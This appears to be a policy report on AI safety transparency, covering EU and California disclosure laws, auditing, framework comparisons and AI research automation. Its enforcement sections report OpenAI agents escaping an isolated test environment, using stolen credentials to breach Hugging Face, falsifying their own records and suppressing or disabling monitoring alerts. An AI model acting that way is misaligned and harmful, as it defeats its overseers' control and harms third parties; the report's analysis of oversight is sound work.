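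The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, under which teams weigh the usefulness of publishing against the effort and other drawbacks. These accounts are a few people's impressions from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much important research companies now withhold.

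Much of the unpublished work probably never became a paper because writing a good one takes time, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Some safety research would also help attackers or make a rival's models more capable, so a company can have good reasons to withhold it.

The post also suggests, more speculatively, that a company may profit from being the only safe one. It could attract cautious business customers, or comply with a strict new law sooner than its rivals. It might also conceal an effective safeguard that costs too much to run, so that nobody asks why the safeguard isn't in use.

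There is better evidence of such motives among self-driving car companies. The post describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in the industry why companies were reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. AI companies have a similar incentive, though they may not think the same way.

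When a company withholds a useful technique, a rival may release a model that the technique would have made safer. Several teams may also spend months solving the same problem. But a company that can't borrow a method has to build its own safety team, which may understand the method better as a result. The post proposes letting outside auditors read unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement. They could tell the public whether a company is sharing enough of its important safety work, without revealing the hazardous parts.

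### When everyone uses the same test

If every company adopts the same test, they all share its blind spots. Suppose five companies build similar models with the same dangerous ability, and a typical test has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that nobody finds the danger is 20% if all five use the same test, but about 0.03% if they use five independent tests.

This argument for variety depends on companies telling each other what they find. If they don't, each company whose test misses the danger will release its model. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one company does so is about 67%, compared with 20% if they all use the same test. Variety without sharing could therefore be worse than uniformity. Real tests are never fully independent, so the actual difference between varied and uniform testing would be smaller, with or without sharing.

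The best arrangement may be for companies to use different tests but report them in a common form, and to have a quick way to warn each other when a test finds a problem. Rivals could then run that test on their own models.

A shared test also becomes unreliable sooner. As more companies use the same questions, the questions become more likely to end up in training data, and developers learn more about what earns a good score. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even knowledge of a test can distort the result. It gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. A developer can benefit from such access without training on the questions, by using them to choose between versions of a model.

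### Standards that age, and standards that sink

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards can do active harm, and that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient a year from now. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which people had assumed text-only models could not do. A safety test based on that assumption would have been out of date almost immediately.

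An outdated standard can be worse than none if a company can use it to advertise its safety. Manheim and colleagues warn of *safety-washing*, in which weak checks make a product look safer than it is. A company that had passed an official but useless test would also have less reason to pay for a better one.

This objection applies more to rules about testing than to rules about reporting. A requirement to use 50 particular questions may be worthless within a year, but readers will still want to know how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Companies could agree on what to report and still disagree about how to test.

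Practices may also drift towards the least demanding one that a company can defend. If a developer spends ten weeks on testing and learns that a rival spent two without losing any customers, its managers will ask whether the other eight weeks were needed. Anthropic used to commit to absolute levels of risk regardless of what its competitors did, and it has already stopped doing so. Written standards can drift too. If the companies have to agree on the text, each one can object to anything it doesn't already do, and the standard may end up listing only practices they already shared.

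### A minimum that can rise

A minimum standard that leaves room for stricter practice would avoid some of these problems. It might require every developer to give its testers at least four weeks and to try several ways of bringing out a model's abilities, while letting each company choose its own tests. This would limit how much a company could cut its testing to get ahead.

Askell and colleagues think this helps explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. AI companies faced much weaker versions of these pressures when the paper came out in 2019.

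Companies may treat a minimum standard as a target. A developer that used to spend ten weeks on testing could cut that to four and still accurately report that it met the standard. Making companies disclose how far they exceed each requirement would help outsiders notice such cuts. Someone also has to raise the minimum as methods improve.

Manheim and colleagues want to give that job to an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep revising the standards for audits. The board would cover how a company develops a model as well as the finished product, and would involve developers, auditors, governments and the public. They take ideas from several industries. American aviation regulators consider what employees think of their company's safety culture. Financial auditors get broad access to internal records but keep them confidential, and the US Food and Drug Administration publishes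 the results of its drug inspections.

A board would solve the problem of outdated standards only if it worked quickly. If it took 18 months to agree on a revision, its new rules would often concern models that companies had already replaced. The board could also come under the influence of the industry it was supposed to check, a danger that Manheim and colleagues recognise from drug regulation. They want the board to be independent, but a few companies hold much of the relevant expertise in AI and most of the data. If those companies also paid for the board, it might update its standards more often but leave them weak.

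### Nuclear reactors after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is one of the few industries where researchers have measured what happened after companies began inspecting each other and sharing what they learned. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*.

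INPO's work resembles several of the ways AI safety methods could spread. It circulates information about problems at members' plants, sends teams to inspect them, accredits training programmes and helps fix recurring faults. By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, counted unplanned outages at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown that puts extreme stress on the equipment. In their data, the plants averaged about 10 unplanned outages per year of running time in 1976–79, 7.5 in 1980–85 and 4 in 1986–91. After adjusting for each plant's maintenance cycle, they found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985.

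The improvement was mainly at plants that had started with a high risk of outages. Most of the others showed no significant change. This pattern is consistent with shared practices helping the worst performers catch up, although some plants with unusually bad early records would probably have improved anyway. Later figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also show improvement, with the average number of unplanned shutdowns falling nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007.

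None of this establishes how much INPO contributed. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, describe a sudden, permanent increase in the intensity of safety regulation after the accident. The commission ordered changes to control rooms and training, inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s kept several closed for years. David and colleagues credit efforts led by the commission. Changes in ownership may also explain some of the later progress. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies.

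INPO may have worked well partly because a regulator backed it. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme for regulating itself. They suggest that the commission's power to monitor plants and impose meaningful sanctions may explain the difference. In the two-company example, such sanctions would be the penalty that makes thorough testing worthwhile when trust is not enough.

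The success of nuclear plants would be harder for AI companies to repeat. Unplanned outages at a plant are easy to count, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. AI has no equivalent measure, and the number of incidents a developer reports depends heavily on how hard it looks for them.

Nuclear plant owners and AI developers also have different financial incentives. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money, so owners profit from many of the same improvements that make a plant safer. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, argues that plant managers in competitive electricity markets have an incentive to avoid safety incidents. An AI developer that shortens its testing may start earning sooner, and most of the cost of a disaster could fall on other people.

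Nuclear companies also have a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that US plants effectively insure one another under federal law and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, and one might even gain customers from a rival's accident, unless the accident frightened people away from AI.

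Reactors also change slowly. An operator who learned in 1982 how another plant had fixed a faulty valve could still use the lesson in 1990. AI companies replace their models within months, so a developer that copies a rival's safeguard may end up applying it to a very different system.

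## What do laws require developers to disclose?

Companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time, but the European Union and California require some disclosure from developers of the most capable models. In the EU, a developer that follows the official code of practice gives a regulator its reasons for thinking a model is safe enough to sell. California mainly requires developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and summarise their risk assessments.

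### The European model report

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate such models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

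A separate Code of Practice gives more detail. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with models in this group. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

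A developer that signs must write a *model report* before it puts a model on the market. In the part most relevant to process transparency, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including how much safety margin it allowed, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators or others outside the company influenced the decision.

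STREAM also recommends that developers state what conditions would change their conclusion. Under the Code, a developer must update its report if one of the conditions it described occurs.

The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. The developer must also elicit those abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse the model, and with at least the tools the model will have when customers use it.

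For each relevant test, the developer supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs. Five samples are enough to show what kind of test it was, but too few to check the grading reliably. If the grader misjudged 10% of the answers, a reader who checked five would have a 41% chance of seeing a mistake, compared with over 99% for a reader who checked 50. The regulator can ask for more samples.

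A developer does not have to say in the report whether its staff disagreed, but it must keep a record of its key decisions on risk and produce it on request. A regulator that suspected a dispute could check that record for signs of one.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Developers send the full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they may redact it only where national security law requires them to. Trade secrets stay in the report, and the office must keep them confidential.

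The report is due by the day the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The office could therefore receive the developer's reasons for launching about three weeks before it receives the evidence. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for the office to approve either document.

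After launch, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's argument. It normally sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer must also describe how it uses a model internally, including to develop other models. But the Code ties the report to a model's sale, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the office received a report.

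The public gets much less, only a summary of the report with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Developers publish it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the Code does not require them to mark what they have removed. A civil society group could learn less about a developer's reasoning from a fully compliant summary than from a good voluntary system card.

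### Outside evaluators under the Code

Before a launch, both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and have expertise in the particular risk. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer decides how much to allow, at least initially.

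The other exception is for a model at least as safe as an earlier one. Apart from negligible differences, it must score no higher than the earlier model on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This exception saves effort on minor models, but it depends on the developer having found the earlier model's problems. The earlier model may not have had a full assessment under the Code if it went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025.

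Evaluators have stronger rights after a launch. A developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with each version's chain of thought where available. If evaluators follow the developer's rules on reporting vulnerabilities, it can't sue them or end their access for publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. By comparison, OpenAI's 2025 contracts required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything.

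### California's approach

In September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their advice as "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing. They also recommended whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harm, and legal protection for outsiders who test models. They took no position on any particular bill.

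SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, covers much of the "trust" half of that advice. The AGORA database of AI laws includes its full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

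These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, and review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law covers *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

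When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The law does not require outside involvement, so a developer could comply by reporting that there was none.

Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

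Ordinary readers can learn more about redactions under SB 53 than under the European Code. A developer may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version and check whether the explanation was honest.

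### One low score under two laws

Suppose both laws applied to the hypothetical developer whose model completed 12 of 50 laboratory tasks, below its threshold of 20. The developer gave the model one attempt at each task and no tools.

In California, the developer could probably comply by publishing its framework and reporting that the model scored 24%, below the threshold. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not lie about the test. But no clause specifically requires it to disclose the number of attempts or explain why 24% was reassuring.

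Under the Code, the AI Office would learn that the model had one attempt and no tools. The office could object that a determined criminal would try more than once and that the test therefore failed the standard for elicitation. It would also have the developer's account of what would change the developer's conclusion. The public might still read only that the model scored below the threshold.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
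|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those with systemic-risk models that sign the Code | Those with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Content | Methods, results, samples and safeguards | A framework, and summaries of assessments and results |
| Interpretation of evidence | Why the risk is acceptable, what would change that, and how the company decided | No separate duty beyond the summaries |
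| Recipient | Full report to the AI Office; summary to the public where necessary | Mostly the public; internal-use summaries and incident reports to a state office |
| Trade secrets | Included for the AI Office, removed for the public | Removed, with a description and a reason |
| Outside checking | Required before release, with two exceptions; further access afterwards | Disclosure of how far outsiders were involved |
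| Penalty | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) applies that cap to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company that expects to earn much more than $1 million by launching early may care more about damage to its reputation than about the California fine.

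### Whose method?

Neither law sets a common test or threshold for companies. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices, but the developer decides how much of them to incorporate.

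This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to eight weeks of testing and does six has broken its own framework, and the state can fine it. If a rival promises only "appropriate" testing and does two weeks, a violation will be much harder to prove. The law requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, so it can't quietly delete a commitment. It is less clear whether reinterpreting an ambiguous sentence, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing, counts as a change.

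Under the European Code, too, companies define their own levels of risk. The levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Two developers could set thresholds of 40% and 60% on the same test. If both models scored 50%, the first developer would have to act on the result and the second might not, and both could be following the Code.

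The Code does more to limit how far developers' thresholds can differ, because each developer has to justify its threshold to the same regulator. The AI Office sees the full reports of every company that signs, which gives it a more complete basis for comparison than anyone else has. It can ask the developer that chose 60% why that is safe when a competitor chose 40%.

Developers must also use testing methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that companies already accept as best. In principle, this minimum rises whenever researchers find a better method, without anyone having to rewrite the Code. It could also lead to long arguments about what the state of the art is. The Code lets a company depart from common practice if it demonstrates results that are equally good or better.

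A company operating in both the EU and California can write one policy for both laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how a developer might do this. It draws mainly on the European Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and companies' existing policies. Such a document may make developers' frameworks more alike in structure and vocabulary, but each developer still has to choose its own thresholds.

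Both laws also leave unspecified which facts a developer should disclose about its internal use of models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A California summary, for example, could include or omit the share of training changes that a human expert reviews.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. The announced penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers. Like California's, these duties centre on a published protocol, though an active office could ask harder questions about the evidence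 behind it.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would go further on outside checking than SB 53 does. How much further depends on whether auditors must judge if a developer's framework is adequate, or only if the developer followed it. If a framework calls for one attempt per task and the developer made one attempt, an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass the developer, even if the auditor thought one attempt was too few.

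Auditors also need rules. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors, but it does not set standards for their qualifications or independence. Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors. Without common qualifications for auditors, companies would have a reason to pick the least demanding one, and the public might learn very little from an annual audit.

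There is no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so developers have no duties under it. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

The federal government does have a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support that commitment.

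If all four count as independent assessment despite their very different terms, a promise of it gives outsiders little idea of how much scrutiny to expect. A company could also appoint an auditor to check that it has a process for approving releases, and never let anyone examine whether the evidence supported a particular release. The board committee might matter more if it received the auditor's full findings, as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will from Transluce.

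### Enforcement so far

The European rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. A request for information is a way to gather evidence and does not necessarily mean that the company has broken the law. A developer that has followed the Code should have much of the material ready, because it must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on sale.

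The most important US case began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

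The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened. It announced in July that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The parties disagree about whether the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and whether it deceived the public about them.

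The attorney general's office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing. The office also says the company has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its strengthened safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If other companies have the same problem, that may weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's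 safeguards were adequate.

The state is relying on older and broader laws than SB 53. According to The Vanguard USA, it is bringing claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. This route probably appeals to the state partly because it could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million per violation available under SB 53.

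Part of the dispute is about disclosure. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company responded with a small amount of public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is also an allegation, but a court can settle it by ordering OpenAI to produce documents. The case could eventually reveal more about the company's decisions than any published report has, unless the judge seals the evidence.

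The complaint also uses OpenAI's publications against it. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had investigated or published less, the state would have had less to cite. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and some may advise their clients to put less in writing.

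A law can reduce the legal risk of disclosure without letting companies hide their failures. Under the European Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under SB 53, a developer is not liable for a false statement about risk that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. Neither rule would stop a prosecutor from using an accurate disclosure as evidence. When deciding on a penalty, a court could still give a company credit for investigating and reporting a problem.

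States besides California are also putting pressure on OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces that a group of 15 states wants the company to account for the breach. Like a request from the Commission, their demand is only a step towards finding out what happened.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

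It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. The law defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Nobody has reported such harm from the attack.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify some of their own records. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The agents were taking a test at the time, though it was about hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. A developer could still argue that it does, or that the deception didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

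The European Code fits the event better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one is hurt. A developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, then updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. That analysis would go further than the outside investigation that OpenAI allowed.

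The Code requires companies to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. This supports applying the Code to unreleased models, such as the one most of OpenAI's agents ran on, though a developer might object that it should not apply before release.

Even if OpenAI reported the attack to California, the public has no right to see the report. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, with the information anonymised and combined. Very few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, so readers may be able to guess which company was involved in a serious incident, but they probably won't learn enough to judge how well the company handled it.

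## How similar have companies' safety practices become?

Two companies can publish nearly identical safety frameworks but test their models differently, or get the same test result and make opposite decisions about it. Frameworks are easier to compare than tests or decisions because anyone can read them, but comparing only frameworks probably makes the companies look more alike than they are.

### The same headings

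In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how they will update the policy. Eleven describe how they protect a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they test, and nine set conditions for stopping a planned release. Eight set conditions for stopping development. Only seven say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. It is strange that the other five leave this out, because almost any model can stay below a threshold if testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities.

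METR checked twelve companies for nine elements and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82%. Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

The companies also worry about many of the same dangers. Eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere, a Canadian developer whose policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The companies agree less on other threats. Six list automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list the manipulation of people.

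### What the frameworks promise

The text under a framework's heading can be a firm commitment or a vague paragraph. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded this text in the same twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

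The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Group of criteria | Lowest and highest scores | Median | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
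| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues call the last column the *peer ceiling*. It combines the highest scores that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. To score higher, it would have to do better on at least one criterion than any of the twelve had promised.

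METR's 82% and SaferAI's median of 18% are based on largely the same documents, but METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues graded how specific and firm it was. For example, METR found something about test timing in nine frameworks, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it with SaferAI. At least four companies must therefore have a passage on timing that commits them to very little. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% because it promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

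All twelve companies also discuss accountability, but seven scored zero on internal audit, and only G42 has a formal management committee for AI risk. None promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

There are reasons not to take the low scores too literally. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard they describe as aspirational, and industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42. The ranking also depends on the choice of evidence. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

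Frameworks can also be a poor guide to what companies do. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, though it had promised to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds.

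Governance scores have the largest gap between the median and the peer ceiling, at 55 percentage points. Setting up a risk committee or giving internal auditors a role requires no scientific breakthrough, and any company can read how a competitor does it. The gap therefore suggests that publishing a good practice isn't enough to spread it. Companies may need more time, or they may have read their rivals' clauses and decided against adopting them.

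### One threat, three definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. METR quotes the wording that applied in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
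| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| Compared with | No baseline in the definition | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the help achieves | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Making a known threat | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |

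The first two definitions are similar, but a model could meet one and not the other. Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through producing a known toxin but couldn't help them spread it. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns making the threat, but it might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires that the person can use the weapon.

Google DeepMind's definition instead requires an estimate of *expected harm*, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 1.5%, expected deaths would rise by 50. Testers need some idea of how often people attempt such attacks and why those attempts fail, as well as what the model knows. They then have to decide whether the increase is severe.

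The definitions differ more at the next level up. Anthropic's higher threshold covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with expert teams. OpenAI's covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process without a person if given access to equipment. A model could plausibly reach either threshold first.

Reed and colleagues compared three system cards from spring 2025 and found that the companies' tests also differed. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on their explanations of elicitation, or how the companies make sure that tests capture a model's full ability. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

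OpenAI has since changed how it reports results. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes with the amount of thinking a model does before answering, instead of giving a single score. This is an improvement, but if a competitor publishes only one score, readers now need to know how much thinking its model did before they can compare it with the right point on OpenAI's curve.

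Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has said it will not release a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and that a model at "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, lists measures that the company "may include" if a model reaches the threshold for misuse. In the policy that METR quotes, Anthropic matched each threshold with required safeguards, but its current policy relies more on an overall argument about risk.

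Crossing a risk threshold no longer puts a model's release in doubt. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry and released them in July 2026, including Luna, the cheapest. The decision depended on the safeguards, which OpenAI adapted to each model. Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, run with new classifiers that check for dangerous subjects and can stop an answer midway. The same risk level can therefore come with different protections even within one company, and protections may differ much more between two companies that both report a "high" biological risk.

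### Counting the work that AI does

Companies have only recently begun to publish how much of their own research AI carries out, so outsiders can watch the practice form. For years the public evidence consisted mostly of benchmarks and scattered remarks by companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence in *When AI Builds AI* as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, instead of labour. They also wanted to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

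In September two companies published figures within eleven days of each other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came first and reported that by mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. A workday here means eight hours of running time. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

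Anthropic followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. For the first, it built an index from internal records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research work at AL3 or above, and 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% at AL4 in February. It found no area at AL5.

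OpenAI published a second report in November, again called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

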